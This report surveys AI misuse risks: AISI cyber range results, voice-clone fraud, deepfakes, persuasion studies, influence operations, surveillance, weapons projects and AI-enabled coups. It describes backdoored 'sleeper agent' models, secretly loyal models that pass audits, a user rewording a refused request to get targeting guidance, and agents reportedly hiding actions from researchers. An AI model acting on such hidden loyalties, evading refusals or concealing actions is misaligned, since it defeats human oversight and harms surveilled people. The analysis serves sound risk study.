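Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the real cases lag behind what the best AI can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these capabilities using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

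AI cyber capability has improved faster than AISI expected. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too.

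AISI next spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before.

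The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users would face, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test is therefore strong evidence that AI can get through a well-built network on its own, but not that it can do so unnoticed.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second ability. For the first, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra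 solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite".

These results go beyond the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which found that AI could automate more and more of an attack but could not yet carry one out by itself. Within ten months, models had carried out entire attacks by themselves, first on a weak simulated network and then on a strong one. The report also identified only isolated semi-autonomous attacks in the real world. Anthropic has since described several operations in which agents targeted multiple victims for hours or days with little supervision.

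Open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks too. In 2025, AISI estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months, and a later comparison found a smaller gap. That comparison came before the jump that began with Mythos Preview, so the gap may have grown since. If it is still under a year, anyone could have a model without safeguards that can solve Zero Energy before the end of 2027.

### Why damage may not keep pace

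Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone attacks, and some developers give their strongest cyber models to defenders first. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

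Once a flaw is found, though, someone has to write the repair, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it, often after checking that it won't break anything else. Attackers can study the published repair to learn where the flaw was, then target organisations that haven't installed it yet. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI will therefore favour attackers for now, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Chismon builds on security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's AI agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does real harm, so organisations are slow to let one act alone.

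In the incidents the NCSC has seen, AI agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good basic security would have stopped nearly all of these attacks. The agents' rapid probing is also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC's annual review, predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their goals.

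The limited reward from attacks also limits the damage. Anthropic points out that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible reward much the same. Criminals may respond by attacking victims who weren't worth the effort before, such as small firms. This would raise the number of attacks more than the total loss.

Late in November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). This can be true even if the number of successful attacks has hardly changed, because criminals who were already active may have switched to AI tools. To know how much damage AI causes, researchers would have to know what the same criminals would have done without it. Victims can rarely tell whether AI chose the target or wrote the malware, and many never report the attack. An AI company sees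 what happens on its own service but often can't see the attack that follows. In February the *International AI Safety Report* said, for reasons like these, that AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks was uncertain. It is still uncertain, although the NCSC's report makes some increase more likely than it was then.

### From test scores to expected losses

Since crime statistics can't settle the question, Murray and colleagues estimate the damage from what AI can do. One of their nine scenarios is a ransomware attack by criminals at the third level of their five-level scale, roughly an organised gang. They divide the attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and estimate the chance that each step succeeds. They then combine the chance of completing every step with the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage from a successful attack to get an expected yearly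 loss.

The test scores come from two sets of tasks. Cybench consists of problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is built around flaws in real software that earned their finders rewards. Experts tie their estimates to tasks of increasing difficulty, so a new model's scores determine which estimates apply, and the formula uses those to calculate a new expected loss.

The calculation for the ransomware scenario works as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose 50 gangs make 40 attempts each a year, or 2,000 in all. Each attempt has a 20% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of spreading far enough, then a 50% chance of forcing a payment or doing serious damage. An attempt therefore has a 5% chance of success, which gives an expected 100 successes a year. At $1 million each, the expected loss is $100 million a year.

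Now suppose the experts think that a model with a certain score would bring in ten more gangs and let every gang make 50 attempts, for a total of 3,000. They raise the chance of getting in to 30% and the chance of success at the last step to 60%, and keep the chance for the middle step unchanged. The overall chance is then 9%, so 270 attempts succeed. If the gangs can also reach slightly richer victims, so that each successful attempt causes a loss of $1.2 million, the expected loss is $324 million, more than triple the earlier figure even though no part of the formula has doubled.

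Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single numbers like these. A computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, which produces a spread of possible losses. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Their estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities, and differed most for AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

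That is a serious weakness now that models are so capable, because the estimates are least certain where they matter most. A further problem is that language models stood in for experts in the other eight scenarios. Where Murray and colleagues could compare the two, the language models roughly matched the humans on probabilities but gave lower figures for quantities, and so for total risk. If the human experts were right, the estimated losses in those eight scenarios are probably too low.

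### Fraud and cloned voices

Fraud takes less technical skill than hacking, and AI helps mostly with impersonation. Software can copy a person's voice from a short recording, such as a video posted online. Criminals then phone a parent and pose as their child in trouble, or phone an employee and pose as the boss requesting an urgent payment. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) after a video call in which the company's finance chief and several colleagues were all fake.

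People are bad at spotting AI copies of voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played listeners a real voice and its AI copy. About 80% of the time, the listeners thought they were hearing the same person. Someone who has just heard that their daughter is in hospital probably isn't listening for differences, as these subjects were.

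AI can also help criminals with the slower parts of fraud. Anthropic's cases include a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. A Russian-speaking group automated account creation at online exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and saved the accounts for later use. It also lured people to fake verification pages, where they completed a real identity check for the criminals. A bank or exchange that relies on such a check may then accept a criminal who is using someone else's identity.

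The number of voice-clone frauds is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries by the security company McAfee, one in ten said that an AI voice scam had targeted them, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. Both figures are unreliable, because McAfee sells protection against scams and a victim usually can't tell a cloned voice from a good impression on a bad line. It is also unclear whether a famous early case involved a cloned voice. In 2019 a British energy company lost €220,000 to a caller who sounded like the head of its parent firm. The company's insurer blamed AI, but nobody published proof.

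Official statistics avoid some of these problems but rarely separate out AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, sorted by type of fraud, such as investment or romance scams, rather than by the tools the criminals used. The total also leaves out victims who don't report because they are ashamed or expect no help. People aged 60 and over reported fraud losses of about $1.9 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission for 2023. The commission estimated that their true losses were between $7.1 billion and $61.5 billion, depending on how many victims did not report. A large increase due to AI could easily go unnoticed within a range that wide.

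### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake shows a real person in a sexual image or video that AI has made or altered, usually without their consent. Before AI, faking such pictures well took skill and time. "Nudify" apps now turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude within seconds, so nearly everyone with a phone can make one, including schoolchildren.

Sexual deepfakes do harm even when they fool no one. A girl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know how it was made. Labels and detection tools therefore help much less against these images than they may against fraud, where a cloned voice is useless once the victim knows it is fake. Some offenders also use sexual deepfakes for blackmail, demanding money or real sexual pictures.

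Most victims of sexual deepfakes are women and girls. The security firm Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, and 96% of them were non-consensual pornography. On the pornographic sites it studied, all the people shown were women. The 96% figure describes videos on public websites before image generators became widely available, though people still cite it as if it were current. It doesn't measure how many people are victims.

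*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, or threatened to. Rates seem to be higher among young people. The child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and about one in 17 said they had been victims. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims within a year. These surveys differ in their questions, countries and dates, so the gap between 2.2% and one in 17 isn't evidence of a trend.

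Researchers can count images without relying on victims to come forward. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of pictures that xAI's chatbot Grok had made and posted on X around the start of 2026. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and the estimate doesn't show how many of the people were real or had consented. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, more than 260 times the 13 it counted the year before. Better searching might explain a twofold or even fourfold rise, but hardly one this large.

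All of these figures miss images that stay on private phones and in closed chat groups. Police records miss even more, because children may fear that their parents will find out or take away their phones, and adults may not want officers to see the pictures. Surveys can count people who never went to the police, but not those who don't know an image of them exists.

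## Propaganda, surveillance and the seizure of power

Unlike most fraudsters and many hackers, who want money, people who misuse AI for political ends want influence or control. They are often governments, companies working for governments, or insiders at trusted organisations. They may have staff, legal authority and a large audience before they use any AI. Some also run the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse.

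### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Propaganda works only if it reaches people and changes their minds. AI is already very good at changing minds when people are willing to listen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, who argued for positions on ten British political issues in text chats. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

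The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up, so a propagandist would lose little persuasive power by making false claims.

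AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

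Few people outside a paid study sit through a 14-minute political argument with a chatbot, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an everyday assistant covertly argues for a political position. They built a chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

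That one conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on this question could be zero. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. This explains only part of why the covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive an argument was twice the average for the whole group, but still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The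 covert chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing, which is a much weaker argument than a debate. Its sentences on the subject came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

A hidden slant seems to work better when people are already talking about the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' attitudes shifted about half as much as in the open conversation on basic income, and some of the shift remained three weeks later. The comparison is loose because the topics differ, but it suggests that a slanted chatbot would most influence people who come to it with political questions. They are a small share of users. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which elections or voting came up in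 about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

Small effects matter more to whoever runs a popular chatbot than to an outsider. At the rate in the experiment, a campaign that got 10,000 people into an open argument would win over about 2,100 of them. If the 1-point effect is real, a company that gave a hidden instruction to a chatbot with 10 million users would win over 100,000. The company would risk being found out, since participants rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. But a determined company could go further than the experiment, which used a deliberately restrained instruction and a model that was not trained specifically to persuade.

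### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to sway the public while hiding who is behind the message. Investigators often rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. In 2024, when OpenAI first reported on operations that used its models, none scored above 2, according to The Record. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo explained that AI could produce content but couldn't get it to people in a way that seemed credible, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

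In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that had solved this problem, a Russian one it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines". Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that they scored 4 and 5 and were the first OpenAI had rated high-impact.

The Russian operators, who received the higher score, ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees did much of the centre's published research in good faith, apparently without knowing they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write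 reports to a superior, but also to fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They said news outlets had picked up their false stories. They had reason to exaggerate their success, but some of the stories did spread far enough to draw official denials.

Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit nearly 100 articles and pitch them to editors under the names of invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) reports that real media outlets published them. The operators also posted AI-written comments in bulk on social media, but the comments attracted little attention.

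Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse shows a similar pattern across nine operations. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites with matching social media accounts. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and switched political sides depending on the customer. Hardly anyone read the articles, and Anthropic rated the operation a 2. Anthropic gave the highest rating in the report, a 4, to the operation of a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who had a radio station. This operator used Claude to write pro-Russian scripts for daily broadcast and to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

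The findings from the experiments and from these operations are consistent because they concern different stages of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people for their attention, and AI is very effective once it has somebody's attention. Velez and colleagues let people use a chatbot for their own purposes, and few arguments reached them. The two operations in October reached readers with the help of unwitting staff and real editors, while AI mainly saved the operators work. The operations' high ratings show that the material spread, but not that readers believed it.

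The Breakout Scale can also underrate operations aimed at a few people. An operation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then to hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Anthropic rated this operation only 2 on the scale, even though AI persuades best in long private conversations and the contacts apparently thought they were talking to the activist they knew.

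### Surveillance with fewer people

Watching a whole population used to take a very large staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees, or about one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as its informants. Computers have since made it easy to collect messages and location records. People still had to read and translate the messages, work out who mattered and write the reports, but AI can now do much of this work.

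Anthropic describes one Chinese operation that monitored Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, followers of Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christians. A single operator appears to have run four streams of work at once, feeding in material in several languages and getting back dossiers on a standard template, with a section for anything that could be used to pressure the person. According to Anthropic, a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work that once needed many teams of analysts. In Iran, a security organisation used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts to watch.

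AI can replace scarce skills as well as routine labour. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and profiled people who might be open to an approach, such as those short of money or separated from their families. It drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies, and acted as an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was convincing. An intelligence service would previously have needed a linguist and a trained case officer for this work.

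In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can identify people by voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings from the movements of phones. An AI model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

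These cases are good evidence that security services use AI in this way, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps them. Anthropic could see what the operators typed, but not how accurate the dossiers were or what happened to most of the people in them. Inaccurate dossiers could still harm people listed by mistake. States also still spend heavily on staff. In February 2026 OpenAI described another effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). AI may let such a state watch more people with the same staff rather than employ fewer staff.

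Claude did not refuse consistently. It declined to help with covert interrogation in the Syrian case and refused explicit requests from the Iranian units to profile people. It was much less likely to refuse to build surveillance software, which can look like ordinary programming. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on potential troublemakers, but the user reworded the request and received guidance that named ten private citizens to target for control.

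### Conventional weapons

Anthropic also found people using Claude to develop conventional weapons or obtain parts and information for them. Of the six cases it describes, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These actors mostly had their own hardware and expertise, and they used AI as extra software engineers.

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and on missiles, including one with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third checking the code. The group split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation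 tools that it could use without Claude.

In Russia, a small team, apparently of freelancers, designed software for a swarm of attack drones. A small onboard language model was supposed to choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that the team flew a swarm. A Chinese researcher's project, which was closer to military planning, consisted of about 16 software modules for finding and jamming air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

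A state with a large defence industry could have hired programmers for all of this, so Claude probably did more to save it time than to give it a new ability. The group in Yemen may have gained more. Weapons that choose their own targets also reduce the number of soldiers who must agree to an attack, which matters for the most extreme political misuse, seizing power.

### How AI could make a coup easier

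Even a dictator with perfect surveillance needs people to make arrests and guard buildings, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Their argument concerns future systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers at least as well as people do. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also ranks the seizure of power among the gravest dangers of AI.

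Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders, and technicians to keep communications and electricity running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems do these jobs and obey one person, that person no longer needs to persuade anybody. The plotters wouldn't have to automate a whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups while other troops stood aside.

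A head of state could acquire such systems openly. For example, a government could buy military robots and have them follow orders from the top of the chain of command. This resembles normal military discipline, except that human soldiers also have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders. Unless somebody builds an equivalent into the robots, they will obey a president who orders them to close the parliament.

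An AI company's leaders, or an insider with access to training, could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally in tests and pass government checks, acting on their behalf only when an opportunity arose. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, such a model could pass its loyalty on to later generations, and fewer human engineers would be involved who might notice.

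Developers can already train a model to misbehave only when a particular cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. However, a model that responds to a date is far simpler than one that serves somebody's interests for years, in situations nobody foresaw, without being detected.

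The last part of the argument is that a few people at a company or in a government might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design. By running huge numbers of copies, a handful of plotters could have the equivalent of a large expert staff. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a large gap in ability before outsiders knew about it. The plotters could use that lead to gain political influence, find weaknesses in military networks or plant hidden loyalties in the systems others rely on.

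Today's evidence supports some of these steps better than others. Anthropic's surveillance cases show AI taking over work from analysts and engineers, some of whom might have objected to doing it. AI's hacking ability is also advancing quickly. But the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that secret mass persuasion would contribute less than people might fear, and nobody has shown AI replacing soldiers on the scale a coup would need.

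The main uncertainty in the argument is probably whether armies will keep people in charge of each use of force. A sceptic can point out that armed forces are slow to adopt new technology and have strong reasons to insist on controls before handing weapons to machines. But competition with other states would push them to loosen those controls, especially in a war, when a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. An automated coup is very hard if people stay in charge, but otherwise the rules built into the machines become as important as the constitution.

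Exclusive access may also be hard to keep. Several companies compete at the frontier and open-weight models are not far behind, so a plotter's opponents would have strong AI too. A lasting monopoly is therefore unlikely if everyone keeps progressing at a similar pace. But if one project pulls ahead quickly and keeps its best system to itself, even a short lead could be enough, since a coup can succeed in days.

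The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If developers can't reliably make a system pursue the goals they intend, someone who gives it control of an army may lose power to it. This risk should deter careful plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead anyway and cause a loss of control as well as a coup. Unreliable AI therefore lowers the chance of a successful human takeover more than it lowers the overall danger.

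Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each route. Developers should train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including the developers' own executives. Auditors should search models and training records for hidden loyalties, and strong security should make it hard for one insider to alter a model unnoticed. Governments should require military AI to obey the law and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model can't control them all. Developers should also share their strongest systems with several institutions, so that the executive branch doesn't have far better AI than the legislature or the courts.

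Sharing powerful models is risky because anyone with access could also use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Giving access only to a few public bodies and outside auditors, rather than releasing the weights to everyone, avoids much of the risk. Davidson and colleagues also argue for settling the rules early, because until it is clear who will end up with the most powerful AI, even ambitious leaders have reason to want protection against their rivals.

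### When the threat actor runs the safeguards

The safeguards that can stop an outside customer from misusing a model offer little protection from the developer's own leaders, who can change the filters, read the logs and decide which accounts to ban. These leaders may also appoint the safety team and choose which test results to publish. Some insiders may be allowed to use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

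Outsiders can detect some forms of abuse without the company's help. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could ask the same questions repeatedly and see whether the answers become more political. This works less well if the chatbot answers selected users differently. It would probably fail against a hidden loyalty with a rare trigger, because auditors might never find the right question. To look for one, they would need access to the model's weights and training records, which they could get only from the company or a government that compels it to provide them.

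A government has even more ways around safeguards. It can change the law, order a company to cooperate, keep what it is doing secret or use a model of its own. Employees and companies can refuse military or surveillance work, as some have, but the government may find another supplier. Courts, legislatures and journalists can restrain a government only if they are independent of it and know what it is doing.

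In the Malian case, the law already required officials to get a court order for certain surveillance records. At the operator's request, the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban could not shut down the system, which runs a local AI model on local computers.

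## How leading researchers describe and rank the dangers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all academics, are among the people whose warnings about AI get the most attention. So are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who run companies that build frontier models. All six worry about both misuse and loss of control. They seem to disagree about which is worse partly because they are answering different questions, such as which danger will arrive first, which would kill the most people, and which the public most needs to hear about.

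### Hinton: misuse is nearer, takeover is worse

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. When he left Google in May 2023, he talked a good deal about misuse. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that "it is hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using AI for bad things. He also described to the BBC a nightmare scenario in which misuse leads to loss of control. A leader such as Vladimir Putin lets robots choose their own subgoals, and the robots decide that they need more power.

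Hinton later told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that misuse by bad actors was "more urgent", but that he had chosen to warn that AI might take over once it was smarter than people because people understood that risk less well. How often he talks about a danger therefore doesn't reliably show how soon he expects it.

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over, which he called a "wild guess" in an interview covered by Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The estimate doesn't include the chance of a catastrophe from misuse. He thinks the pursuit of profit makes both more likely, and gives mass surveillance as an example of misuse.

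By September 2026, Hinton was describing dangers from AI that did not require a bad actor. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that he still named Putin as someone who could give an AI harmful goals, but put more weight on the danger from harmless goals. An AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the simplest way is to get rid of people. A really smart AI would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in, but it might still take control away from people because that is an efficient way to get things done. Hinton pointed to the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together and hid what they had done from the researchers.

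In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked him in November whether AI might really exterminate humanity, and he answered that there was "a significant chance". He still ranks takeover as a greater danger than misuse, as he did in 2023. But he now seems to think takeover is much closer, which weakens the case for putting misuse first because it is more urgent.

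### Bengio and Russell

Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, tends to treat misuse and loss of control as one problem. At the NeurIPS research conference in December 2025, he worried that AI systems might deceive their creators and that people with very powerful AI might use it to sway public opinion for political advantage. He put the catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. Landymore reports these remarks in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, which summarises an article by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic. Reisner complained that Bengio had passed over the fake videos already circulating.

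The fears of misuse and of losing control of AI are connected when power is concentrated. The few people who control a very powerful system are the best placed to misuse it, and it would have to deceive them to escape control. Limiting how much AI power any one group can hold would therefore help with both dangers. But someone who fears lone terrorists most may want fewer people to have access to the best models, which leaves more power with those few.

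Bengio became more worried when systems such as ChatGPT proved far more capable than he had expected. He told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that "the shorter timeline is more worrisome", according to IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. He called for international rules like those on nuclear technology. His later range of three to 20 years is wide enough to fit very different policies.

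He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, but it doesn't give his own ranking of the risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel, and the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. It groups the risks without ranking them. Bengio also has an institutional stake, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer kinds of AI and is easier to justify if people fear the present kind.

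Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified at the same hearing. He said that the way AI works makes it harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies. Control has been his main research subject for years. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. He leads a research centre that works on this problem, so he has a professional interest in it, but a much smaller financial interest than a chief executive has.

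Among misuses of AI, Russell has campaigned most against autonomous weapons. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill chosen people. He argues that such weapons would let very few people carry out a mass attack. A million rifles are useless without a million people to fire them, but one person could launch a million small drones that find their own targets. He treats this as a separate problem from keeping AI under human control. It needs a separate remedy because these weapons would be dangerous even if they did exactly what their owners wanted.

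### Amodei's changing order

Amodei has published the most detailed rankings of the six, and he has changed them as AI has developed. At the July 2023 hearing, he sorted the risks by when he expected them (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). The short-term risks included bias and misinformation. The medium-term risks, two to three years away, centred on people misusing AI for large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Loss of control was a long-term risk, for when systems could act in the world with more autonomy.

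Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked US senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, which he said had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). He thought the long-term risks were no less serious but were too abstract and distant to make policy about directly, and that governments could practise on the nearer ones.

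Amodei's January 2026 ranking, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is more complicated. He starts with a thought experiment about AI that might exist within a few years, comparing it to a new country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its people, and whether a dictator could use it to dominate everyone else. Amodei addresses these questions in separate chapters on loss of control, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. Two more chapters cover economic disruption and indirect effects.

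Amodei separates the two kinds of misuse because different people would commit them. Individuals and small groups might use AI to kill large numbers of people. Biology is "by far" his greatest worry there, because an engineered disease could kill millions and is hard to defend against. He ranks cyberattacks lower because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

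The seizure of power, which states and large organisations are more likely to attempt, worries him "likely substantially more". He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the potential culprits, because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and an existing surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. He warns that a company could "brainwash" its huge number of users.

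He doesn't say clearly where loss of control belongs in relation to these. He treats it as a real risk that is hard to estimate, and rejects the views that it is impossible or inevitable.

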